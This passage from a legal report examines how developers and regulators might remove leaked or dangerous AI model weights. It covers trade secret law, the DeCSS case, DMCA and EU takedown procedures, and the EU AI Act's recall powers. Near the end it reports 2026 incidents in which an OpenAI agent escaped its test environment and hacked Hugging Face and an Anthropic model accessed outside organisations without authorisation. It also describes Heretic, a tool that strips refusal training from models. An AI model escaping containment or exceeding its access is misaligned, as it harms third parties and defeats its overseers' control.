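A federal officer carries out the seizure, and the developer may not take part. The court keeps any seized drive disconnected from the internet and normally holds a hearing within seven days, where the developer must justify the order. The developer must also post security, and anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure can sue the developer.

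IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment* (2021) advises applicants to stress a defendant's computer skills, because a skilled person can more easily hide or spread the material. Most people capable of stealing weights would have such skills. Judges have seldom granted seizures, though. Five Minute Law's *Ex Parte Seizure Orders Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) explains that an ordinary restraining order is already powerful, and that most courts asked for a seizure had found a restraining order sufficient.

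Seizure is particularly ill-suited to a file that has already been passed on. A developer could not use it against a model hub or a business that had merely received the weights, because neither used improper means. Seizing the thief's laptop also would not remove a copy kept in rented cloud storage.

In the EU, Directive 2016/943 sets minimum rules that member states write into national law. Once a court finds that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed a trade secret, it can order that person to destroy any electronic file containing the secret or hand it to the claimant. This power plainly covers a weights file. The court can also order a recall of "infringing goods", meaning goods that benefit significantly from the stolen secret. A robot that runs on stolen weights would probably count, but it is less clear that a downloadable model or an online service is a "good".

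European judges must consider whether these measures are proportionate. If someone obtained the secret innocently and would suffer disproportionate harm from having to stop using it, judges can also let them continue in return for compensation. A company that had unknowingly built its business on a leaked model might therefore be allowed to keep the model.

### The DeCSS case

The best-known American case on trade secrets that reach the internet concerned the Content Scrambling System (CSS), which studios used to scramble the films on DVDs. A DVD player needed a secret key to unscramble the films. The DVD Copy Control Association licensed CSS to manufacturers, who had to keep it confidential.

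DeCSS, a program that could unscramble DVDs, appeared online on October 6, 1999, and a readable version of its code followed about three weeks later. The association believed that Jon Johansen, a Norwegian, had written the program after reverse engineering software from Xing, one of the association's licensees. Xing's user agreement prohibited reverse engineering.

In November, lawyers for the film industry sent 66 letters to websites and internet providers, and about 25 sites came down. When the association sued on December 27, it told the court that at least 118 web pages, in 11 US states and 11 countries, had displayed the program or linked to it. About 93 still did. The lawsuit prompted more copying. Programmers handed out disks at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts and held contests for ideas on how to spread it.

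One of the defendants, Andrew Bunner, had posted DeCSS on his website because he thought it would help Linux users play DVDs. In January 2000 a trial judge ordered him and the other defendants to stop posting it. Bunner appealed on free speech grounds. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that computer code can be protected speech, but that a properly issued trade secret injunction does not violate free speech, because its purpose is to protect the secret and not to suppress a message. The justices assumed the trial judge's factual findings were correct and told the lower court to check them.

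In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal threw out the injunction because the evidence did not support it. Nobody had shown when Bunner first posted the DeCSS program. By the first week of November, online magazines were telling readers that they could download it free, so there may have been no secret left for him to disclose. Even if he had posted it earlier, everyone most interested in it could get it by the time the association sued. An order against Bunner could no longer protect the secret, so it restricted his speech for no good reason.

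The court also found very little evidence that Johansen had broken an enforceable contract. But it was ruling on a preliminary injunction and did not finally decide whether CSS was still a secret.

In DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner, the association waited almost 12 weeks to sue over DeCSS, a DVD decryption program, and lost its preliminary injunction on appeal because the program had already spread widely online. A large model's weights are much bigger than DeCSS, but LLaMA's still reached BitTorrent in about a week. A developer that waited as long as the association did would probably lose for the same reason.

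### Whether a thief's upload should end the secret

The trial judge in *Bunner* had seen that if posting a secret online destroys it, a thief's best move is to post it as quickly and widely as possible. The association also argued that people who knew the information was stolen should not escape liability just because many others had it. It cited *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber* (1966), in which a federal appeals court held that a company could not escape liability for taking a secret by publishing it afterwards.

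The Court of Appeal had a good answer to the association. The claimant in *Underwater Storage* wanted compensation from the original wrongdoer, who still owes it after the secret is published. The court in that case also accepted that "the rest of the world may well have a right to copy" a secret once it is out. If knowing about the theft were enough for liability, almost anyone who passed on information from a well-publicised leak would be breaking the law.

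Holding the original wrongdoer liable is less help when nobody can find them. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal judge worried that an anonymous or penniless person could permanently destroy a valuable secret, leaving nobody to hold liable. The EU directive deals with part of the problem. A person under an injunction can have it lifted if the information stops being secret and that person was not responsible for the disclosure. A thief therefore cannot escape an order by uploading the weights, although someone who downloaded them from an unrelated source could still benefit from the loss of secrecy.

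The Court of Appeal said information can remain a trade secret after publication that is obscure, brief or otherwise limited, as long as it does not become generally known to the people who would value it. If an intruder posted weights on a little-used forum and the host removed them after two downloads, a judge could reasonably treat the weights as still secret and order both downloaders to delete their copies.

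### When a later holder has reason to know

Even while the weights remain a trade secret, a person who gets them second-hand is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the weights came from someone who had obtained them improperly. California's statute applies this test when the person acquires the secret and again at each disclosure or use. The EU directive similarly covers anyone who "ought" to have known.

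Someone who follows a link headed "leaked weights" plainly has reason to know the weights were stolen, but a business that finds the same file on a model hub, under a new name and with an ordinary open-source licence, may not. If the business received a letter explaining the theft, it would know of the theft in any later use. The developer would need proof that the letter went to the right person. In *Bunner*, the evidence described 66 letters, none of them addressed to Bunner.

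It can also be hard to show that a company is responsible for what its new employees took from their previous employer. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over confidential material that former xAI employees had allegedly stolen. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced the theft, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft*. xAI revised its complaint, but the court dismissed it again in June and refused to let xAI amend it again. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

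That dispute involved source code, whose use is especially hard to trace. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that without deep access to the defendant's systems, it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a finished model. Stolen weights should be easier to identify, since an expert can compare two files directly, much as the Beijing court compared Douyin's model with its rival's. But the expert needs the suspected weights, which a company hosting a stolen model does not show to customers.

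### Damages and prosecution

After publication, the developer's best claim is usually against whoever stole or leaked the weights. A US court can award the developer its losses plus any further gains the thief made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. Few individuals could pay damages as large as a leading model's training costs, let alone pay for harm caused by copies they no longer control.

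Prosecutors can also charge the thief with theft of trade secrets, which carries up to 10 years in prison per count. If the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, prosecutors can charge economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years.

The most prominent AI prosecution so far ended in a much shorter sentence. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The material described Google's chips and the systems that connect them into AI supercomputers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. It did not consist of model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

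In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's espionage convictions, Reuters reported in *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with its government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

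A prosecution punishes the thief and may deter others, but it does not recover the information. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google's material was "still gone" regardless of which charges survived.

No reported US case from 2025 or 2026 appears to concern the theft of model weights themselves, so any statement about how a court would apply *Bunner* to them is a prediction.

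People who later download a leaked model face less risk of prosecution than the person who stole it. The federal theft offence can cover someone who receives a trade secret knowing it was stolen, but prosecutors must also prove that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. A hobbyist who runs a leaked model out of curiosity is unlikely to meet these requirements.

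### When the developer publishes the weights

A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download permanently gives up any trade secret in them. Taking down the download page later does not make them secret again. A licence that bans harmful uses does not keep them secret either, if anyone who accepts it can have the file. The Court of Appeal noted in *Bunner* that states cannot use trade secret law to remove information from the public domain.

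After a model's weights are published, the developer can still keep its training data, its methods and the weights of its next model secret. It can also let selected outsiders test a model before release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, without losing trade secret protection if the testers agree to keep the weights confidential.

### A remedy the developer may not want

Only the owner of a trade secret can sue over it. If an outside researcher discovers that a leaked model is good at attacking hospital networks, neither the researcher nor the hospitals can bring a trade secret claim to get copies destroyed.

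The developer may have commercial reasons not to sue. A lawsuit draws attention to the leak, and the defendant will want to examine the security failures that made it possible. The developer can also settle, perhaps by selling the defendant a licence. In exceptional circumstances, a US court can allow future use in return for a royalty. In either case, the developer would be paid, but the model would be as dangerous as before.

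Section 1836(a) also lets the US Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against any violation of the federal trade secret laws, without waiting for the developer to sue. The government would probably still need the developer's help to prove that the weights had been valuable and well protected. This power covers only secrets, so the government can't use it against a model that its developer deliberately published.

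### Claims against the five holders

If an intruder steals the weights in the five-holder case and posts them on the hub, the developer's chances of a trade secret remedy depend heavily on how soon it acts.

| Holder | If the developer acts before the weights spread widely | If it acts after they have spread |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can secure or delete its own copies without a court | Can still do so, with no effect on other copies |
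| The model hub | May face an order to stop supplying and delete the file once it has reason to know of the theft, subject to any legal protection for hosts | Weak claim if the file is easy to get elsewhere |
| The cloud company | May face an order to stop serving and delete the model once it has reason to know | Weak claim over new use, but possible damages for knowing use while the weights were secret |
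| The business | May face an order to stop running and delete the model once it has reason to know | Same as for the cloud company |
| The anonymous person abroad | May face a deletion order if someone can identify them and a court has power over them | Little prospect of an effective order |

People discover the model's danger only after some months, when the weights have probably spread widely. The developer's best chance of containing them would have been earlier, when its only reason to sue was commercial. The intruder remains liable, but other people can now supply the file too.

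The US statute covers conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if an act furthering the offence took place in the United States. Breaking into a server in California would meet the second condition. A foreigner who later downloads the weights from another foreigner's computer may have done nothing in the United States.

If the developer published the weights itself, it has no trade secret claim over them against any of the other four.

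## Takedown of hosted copies

A developer can often get a file removed from a website without going to court by sending the site a notice. The site usually removes the file and leaves any argument about rights for later. Meta sent such notices after LLaMA leaked in 2023, and Anthropic did so in 2026 after it accidentally released the source code of one of its products.

### The US notice procedure

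The US procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Congress wanted websites to be able to store users' material without facing ruinous lawsuits over it. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the result as a "grand bargain". The host gets a "safe harbor" from most liability in return for cooperating with copyright owners. It must act when it receives a proper notice, but it doesn't have to search for infringing files.

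govinfo's *Limitations on liability relating to material online* gives the official text of the law, section 512 of title 17 of the US Code. A notice must:

- carry the sender's signature and contact details;
- identify the copyrighted work;
- identify the material to remove, with enough detail for the host to find it;
- state a good-faith belief that neither the owner, its agent nor the law permits the use;
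- state that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner of an exclusive right.

The penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to be authorized to act for the owner, so a sender who is wrong about whether the file infringes has not committed perjury.

The host must then remove the file or block access to it "expeditiously", which the statute does not define in days. It must also promptly tell the uploader, who can reply with a counter-notice. In it, the uploader must state under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith that the host removed the file because of a mistake or misidentification. They must also give their name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host passes all of this to the sender of the takedown notice, so an anonymous leaker is unlikely to object.

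According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a host that receives a valid counter-notice must restore the file within 10 to 14 business days, and no sooner, unless it learns that the sender of the takedown notice has sued to stop the uploader. If nobody contests the notice, the file can stay off the site indefinitely.

An American developer might struggle to sue over weights that quickly, because the Supreme Court held in 2019 that a pending application for copyright registration is not enough to bring a suit. The developer could pay the Copyright Office for a faster decision. If the Office refused registration, the developer could still sue, but the Office would already have found that it had no copyright. The registration requirement does not apply to foreign works, so a French developer could go straight to court.

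Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice must pay for the harm it causes, including legal fees. In 2003, somebody leaked internal emails from Diebold, a maker of voting machines, that discussed flaws in the machines. Diebold sent notices to internet providers whose customers had posted or linked to the emails. A federal judge ruled that Diebold had broken the rule against misrepresentation, because no reasonable copyright holder could have thought copyright prohibited publishing the parts about technical problems in that way. Diebold paid $125,000.

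### Notices from senders without copyright

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, accepts DMCA complaints only about works that copyright protects, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*. If weights fall outside copyright, a developer cannot truthfully identify a copyrighted work or claim to act for the owner of an exclusive right. Henderson and Lemley therefore conclude that the DMCA offers developers "limited recourse".

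A host that ignored such a notice would owe the sender nothing under copyright law. Section 512 doesn't require hosts to remove anything. A host that refuses only loses a defence against an infringement claim, and that claim would fail anyway if there is no copyright in the weights.

Most hosts comply anyway, because they risk more by leaving a file up than by removing it. A host that wrongly leaves a file up may face damages, which GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* puts at up to $150,000. Section 512 protects a host from the uploader's claims over a wrongful removal if it acted in good faith and follows the counter-notice steps. GitHub checks whether a notice is complete and leaves the merits to the two sides, so a weak copyright claim can get a file removed as quickly as a strong one.

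The penalty for false claims does little to change this. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the sender of a takedown notice must consider whether the law permits the use of the work. But a sender who sincerely concludes that it doesn't avoids the penalty, even if a court would disagree. No US court has settled whether copyright covers weights, so a developer can sincerely believe that it does, though that would be harder after losing a case on the point.

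Hosts sometimes reverse a takedown. In October 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after a complaint from the Recording Industry Association of America. The association mainly argued that the program broke a separate ban on tools that get around copy protection. GitHub restored the program the following month after an outcry. The digital rights group EFF objected to the association "shoehorning" that ban into a procedure meant for infringing copies.

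### The LLaMA notice

On March 20, 2023, about two and a half weeks after LLaMA leaked, a company acting for Meta complained to GitHub about llama-dl, a repository (project folder) with a script that downloaded the weights from another server. Removing the repository would make the weights harder to find but would not delete them from that server.

In the notice, Meta (2023) claimed to own copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights in LLaMA, but did not explain what made the model a work of authorship. It also asserted that all or most of the repository's forks, which are linked copies made by other users, infringed to the same extent. Because there were more than 100 forks, GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

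The person behind llama-dl sent a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. GitHub restored the repository, and Meta had apparently taken no further legal action by early 2024, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. Meta could therefore have asked a court whether it owned copyright in LLaMA, but chose not to. It had little to gain by then, because the weights were still circulating on BitTorrent and in July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted its licence.

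### Notices in 2026

The largest recent takedown by an AI company involved source code rather than model weights. On March 31, 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that Anthropic had accidentally released 512,000 lines of code for Claude Code, a program that uses the company's models to write software. The release included no model weights. Users soon copied the code to GitHub, and Anthropic sent a takedown notice.

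GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories after Anthropic sent a copyright takedown request over leaked Claude Code. Many were legitimate forks of a repository that Anthropic had made public, and the company called their removal an accident, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks (Jenkins, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, 2026). Jenkins adds that AI had reportedly written around 90% of Claude Code, so even Anthropic's copyright in the program was open to question. Some programmers suggested requiring a refundable deposit from anyone who sends a notice.

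The ideas in the code remained available after the takedown. Sigrid Jin, a developer in Korea, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the program's core in another programming language, Python. Jin wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to Slashdot. The new version, Claw-Code, received 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still online at the end of April. Nobody can rewrite weights this way, and the nearest equivalent is to distil a new model from the original.

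In May 2026, a company representing Meta sent a legal notice about model weights to the project behind Heretic, a free tool that strips trained refusals out of open-weight models. The project had also published altered models, and after the notice it removed every one derived from Llama from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. The project also began setting up mirrors of its software, starting with one in Germany, and working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one host.

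Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 describes the trained weights as part of its "proprietary" materials. The Heretic project complied without a court deciding whether the weights were proprietary. This is the most relevant example for a dangerous model because Meta successfully targeted derivatives with their safeguards removed. But the project was known and chose to cooperate, and other people had been free to download the models until then.

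### Reports and orders in the EU

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives private individuals a way to report illegal content, and they do not have to own anything to use it. The act also sets common rules for official orders to remove such content. It applies to hosts that offer services in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere, so it covers both GitHub and Hugging Face.

Anyone can send a report under Article 16. The report must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and include a statement of good faith. It must normally include the reporter's name and email address. The host has to consider the report carefully and tell the reporter its decision, but it can disagree with the report.

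A host generally isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. If a report would let a diligent host recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination", the host counts as knowing and must act quickly to keep its protection from liability. This test works much better for an obviously illegal photograph than for weights. To judge a report about a leaked model, a hub's staff might have to establish who trained it, whether it was still secret and what the uploader had agreed to. They could reasonably say that this requires a detailed legal examination.

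The EU procedure also has no equivalent of the 10-to-14-day wait, so a file does not come back automatically if the reporter fails to sue. A large platform that removes a file must give the uploader reasons and at least six months to complain through its internal system.

Under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, an order from a court or national authority must give its legal basis and reasons, identify the content precisely and explain how to challenge it. The host must then report what it has done. AKOS's *Decisions to act against illegal content* explains that the authority forwards the order and the host's answer to its country's Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that oversees the Act there.

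Article 9 does not give any authority the power to order a takedown, which has to come from another EU or national law. The national laws differ considerably, as Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services* notes. An order's geographical reach must be no wider than its purpose strictly requires. If only one country prohibited a model, a hub might comply by blocking downloads in that country alone.

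### When a weights file is illegal content

Under the Digital Services Act, information is illegal content if it breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity such as selling a product. A model's ability to cause harm does not meet this definition, so someone who wants its weights removed must find another law that the file or its distribution breaks.

Trade secret law is probably the best basis for requesting the takedown of leaked weights. A developer can report the file as an unlawfully disclosed secret without claiming copyright. However, the United States has no notice procedure for trade secrets comparable to section 512, which covers only copyright.

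An American host may be safe from a federal trade secret claim even after a warning. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property. But Congress specified that the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not count as an intellectual property law under other federal statutes. In 2018 a federal court in Massachusetts relied on this when it dismissed a trade secret claim against Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. A model hub could make the same argument.

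Once a developer deliberately releases a model's weights, it can no longer protect them as a trade secret. The developer might still claim a database right, and a publisher might argue that the weights contain copies of its books, but neither claim depends on whether the model is dangerous.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise distributing a computer program designed or adapted primarily for attacks on information systems, if the distributor acts without right and intends it to be used for such attacks. A derivative model fine-tuned to break into networks and advertised for that purpose might meet this definition, but a general model that happens to be good at hacking would not.

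### Removal under a host's own rules

A hub can also remove a model because it doesn't want to host it. Uploaders accept the hub's terms when they open an account, and those terms normally let the hub remove material that breaks its rules. Nobody has to own the weights or prove that they are illegal. Section 230 gives American sites considerable protection when they remove material in good faith. The EU requires hosts to publish their rules, apply them fairly and explain their decisions.

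Hugging Face used this kind of authority in June 2022 against GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, had made it by fine-tuning an open-weight model on posts from a notoriously offensive section of 4chan, and then used it to run bots that posted there. Hugging Face restricted downloads, then disabled them, citing the risk that people would use the model for harassment and hate speech. Copies remained available by BitTorrent, and guides to running models at home listed where to find them.

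Hugging Face also lets users flag models publicly, even if they own no rights in them. In *Legal issue(s)*, a user complained that somebody had reposted a Mistral model without its research licence. The user asked the uploader to add the licence and access controls or take the model down, and another user replied with insults.

Takedown by the hosting hub is potentially the fastest way to remove a dangerous model, because the hub can act on its own judgment as soon as it learns of the problem. A takedown request is also the easiest kind to refuse, because a hospital that fears an attack can ask a hub to apply its rules but usually can't force it to. Another hub may also have different rules.

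### miqu and Stable Diffusion 1.5

A developer may choose not to use any of these procedures. In late January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to the files on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. In early tests, the model did better than the strongest model that Mistral, a French developer, had published.

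Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model posted on Hugging Face was an old Mistral model. An "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy. Mensch didn't ask Hugging Face to remove it, but left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. A user did report the page. One reply, in *Ethical issue(s)*, argued for keeping the model up because "the cat's out of the bag". Other users converted the weights to new formats and merged them into larger models.

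A copyright notice from Mistral would have raised an awkward question about whose work miqu was. Mistral had made it by further training Meta's Llama 2, so if copyright did protect weights, Meta might have had a claim to it as well.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was the target of an attempted takedown and was later taken down voluntarily. Runway, an American company that helped create the model, published the weights on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for computing power, asked Hugging Face to remove them, calling them a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face left the weights up throughout the dispute and marked the page as disputed while it waited for a formal legal request. Runway's chief executive replied publicly that the release continued Runway's own research, and Stability soon withdrew its request.

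Runway itself removed the page in August 2024. By then, researchers at Stanford had found links to child sexual abuse images in the public dataset used to train the model, and had recommended that sites stop, where feasible, distributing versions without safeguards. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. Other users put the same weights on a new Hugging Face page, which is labelled as a mirror with no connection to Runway. The original licence allowed redistribution, so Runway had no obvious grounds to object.

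### How often removed models return

No published study appears to have measured how many copies of a model's weights return after a takedown, or how many of its derivatives stay online. The best available figure comes from Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which banned models that imitate real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. In July the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the removed models were on Hugging Face, where users had organised to save them. The figure doesn't show what share of all the removed models these were, or how many people still downloaded them.

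GitHub publishes takedown figures that cover all kinds of software. Notices removed 20,517 projects in 2023, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024). Jenkins reports that 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, or about 18 per notice. A single notice can remove many copies when a site keeps track of linked copies, but these figures do not measure how many came back.

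GitHub bars users from reposting identical content unless they go through its process. But section 512 and the Digital Services Act generally don't require hosts to watch for new copies, so the sender of a takedown notice usually has to find each one and complain again.

Derivatives take more work to take down. Many Hugging Face pages name the model that the uploader started from, and the site uses this information to list known derivatives. A developer could send a notice about each model on that list. But uploaders supply the information themselves, so someone trying to avoid a takedown can leave it out.

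### Takedown and the five holders

In the five-holder case, the model hub is the natural target for a takedown request. If an intruder stole the weights, the developer can send the hub a copyright notice in the United States, report a stolen trade secret in the EU, or ask the hub to apply its own rules. The hub will probably remove the file, at least at first. If the developer published the weights itself under a permissive licence, it has already authorised the copying. A notice claiming otherwise would risk the penalty for false claims, so the developer would have to rely on the hub's rules or on a law against the model itself. It can still delete its own download page, as Runway did.

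The cloud company's position depends on who chose the model. If a customer uploaded the weights to rented machines, the company is a host and can receive takedown notices about them. If the company selected the model and sells access to it, the copy is its own, and the safe harbour for user uploads does not apply. A takedown notice then has the same effect as any other letter threatening a lawsuit. The same is true for a business that runs the model on its own machines, because there is no host between it and the developer.

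The anonymous person is hardest to reach. A developer could send notices to any website where that person posts the file, but BitTorrent has no host to notify. Section 512 lets a copyright owner subpoena a host for an uploader's identity, but the developer would again have to claim copyright. The D.C. Circuit also held in 2003 that such a subpoena cannot be used against an internet provider that merely carries a user's traffic. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) argues that EU copyright law relied on people sharing material through a few large platforms. A person who runs a downloaded model at home no longer needs a platform.

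## Product recall and market withdrawal

Product safety law puts duties on whoever made or supplied a product, even after someone else has bought it. In June 2016 IKEA recalled about 29 million chests and dressers in the United States because they could tip over and crush children. IKEA no longer owned the furniture, but under an agreement with the US consumer safety regulator it stopped selling the unsafe designs and offered owners a refund or a free kit for attaching the furniture to a wall.

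Product recall suits weights that may have no owner and may no longer be secret. To order a developer to recall a model, a regulator has to show that the developer supplied it and that the statute's grounds for recall are met.

To recall a product, a regulator needs a supplier it can find, and the supplier needs some way to affect products that other people now hold. IKEA's dresser recall depended on customers hearing about it and responding. In 2017 IKEA repeated the announcement after another child died under a recalled dresser.

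### The European Commission's powers over models

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission seek the recall of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks well. The Commission enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. Its powers to demand access, request changes and impose fines began on August 2, 2026.

These powers apply to a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere and can supply the model for free, as long as it does so in the course of a commercial activity. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a developer uploads its model to a hub, the provider is the developer rather than the hub. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the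 Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer.

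A dangerous model could fall below that line. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model in the five-holder case learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), about as many as Meta used for Llama 3. A standard estimate multiplies parameters by tokens by six:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The Commission would have to designate this model before the extra duties applied.

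The Commission can begin an inquiry by requesting documents. If the documents don't show whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition). The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, but only if the model already has systemic-risk status.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the evaluators can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, along with every kind of access the provider's own employees have. Access to the weights is particularly useful because evaluators can remove the safeguards and see what the model does without them. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. These rules took effect on August 10,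 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A recall does not require such an evaluation and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Because a recall is the most drastic of these measures, a court would probably still expect strong evidence that it was necessary.

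The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

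Under these articles, officials cannot delete a model themselves. Their leverage is mainly financial and would be weaker against a provider with no money or business in the EU.

The 2026 rules also let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and the Commission must first make an initial finding that the provider broke the Act. A provider might challenge this procedure by arguing that blocking a model goes well beyond the powers under which the Commission adopted the rules, which are powers to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines.

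The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those are insufficient, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the model rules, so until then the Commission will find it harder to base a recall of an older model on a breach of those rules.

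### What it means to recall a model

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the "recall of an AI system" and the "withdrawal of an AI system", but the EU AI Act does not define the recall or withdrawal of a model. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot with a model inside it. The EU left both definitions unchanged when it amended the Act in 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows.

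The Commission can probably still order a model recalled even though the definitions of withdrawal and recall were written for systems, because Article 93 expressly mentions recalling "the model" and a court would be reluctant to make those words meaningless. The court would more likely adapt the definitions, so that a withdrawal would aim to prevent further supply of the model and a recall would aim to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled.

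Under these definitions, a measure only has to *aim* at its result, so a provider could carry out a recall properly even if some copies survived.

The Act's definition of a recall also covers only systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If the same limit applied to models, a recall would cover a hospital's copy but not a hobbyist's. The Commission could reply that Article 93, which concerns models, contains no such limit. No court appears to have ruled on this.

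### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

The Commission's first major test of these powers concerns models that escaped from testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

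On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Nothing public suggests that the Commission has asked either company to withdraw or recall a model.

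The companies may have a good argument that the Act does not cover these incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned this because both incidents happened during testing. If the experts are right, the Commission may have little power over an unreleased model, even if it has already attacked someone.

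### When people have already downloaded the weights

If the Commission asked the provider of an open-weight model to recall it, the provider could remove the file from its own download page, ask hubs to remove other copies, publish a corrected version and tell known users to replace the old one. Some providers require people to share their contact details before downloading a model from Hugging Face, so they could write to those people directly. Those providers wouldn't have contact details for anyone who got the file from a friend or another website.

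*Beyond the Binary* concludes that an open-weight model cannot be recalled once its developer has released it. This is true if a recall has to recover every copy. A partial recall would not stop a criminal from keeping the dangerous version, but it could still be worthwhile because many businesses would rather install a corrected model than keep using one that a regulator considers dangerous.

The Commission would have a stronger case if it requested specific steps with deadlines. It could fairly call a provider negligent for leaving its download page up, but not for failing to find an anonymous person with a copy on a private computer.

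A provider might also respond by blocking downloads only in Europe, because Article 93 concerns availability on the EU market. Europeans could still get the file by using a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, or from someone outside the EU.

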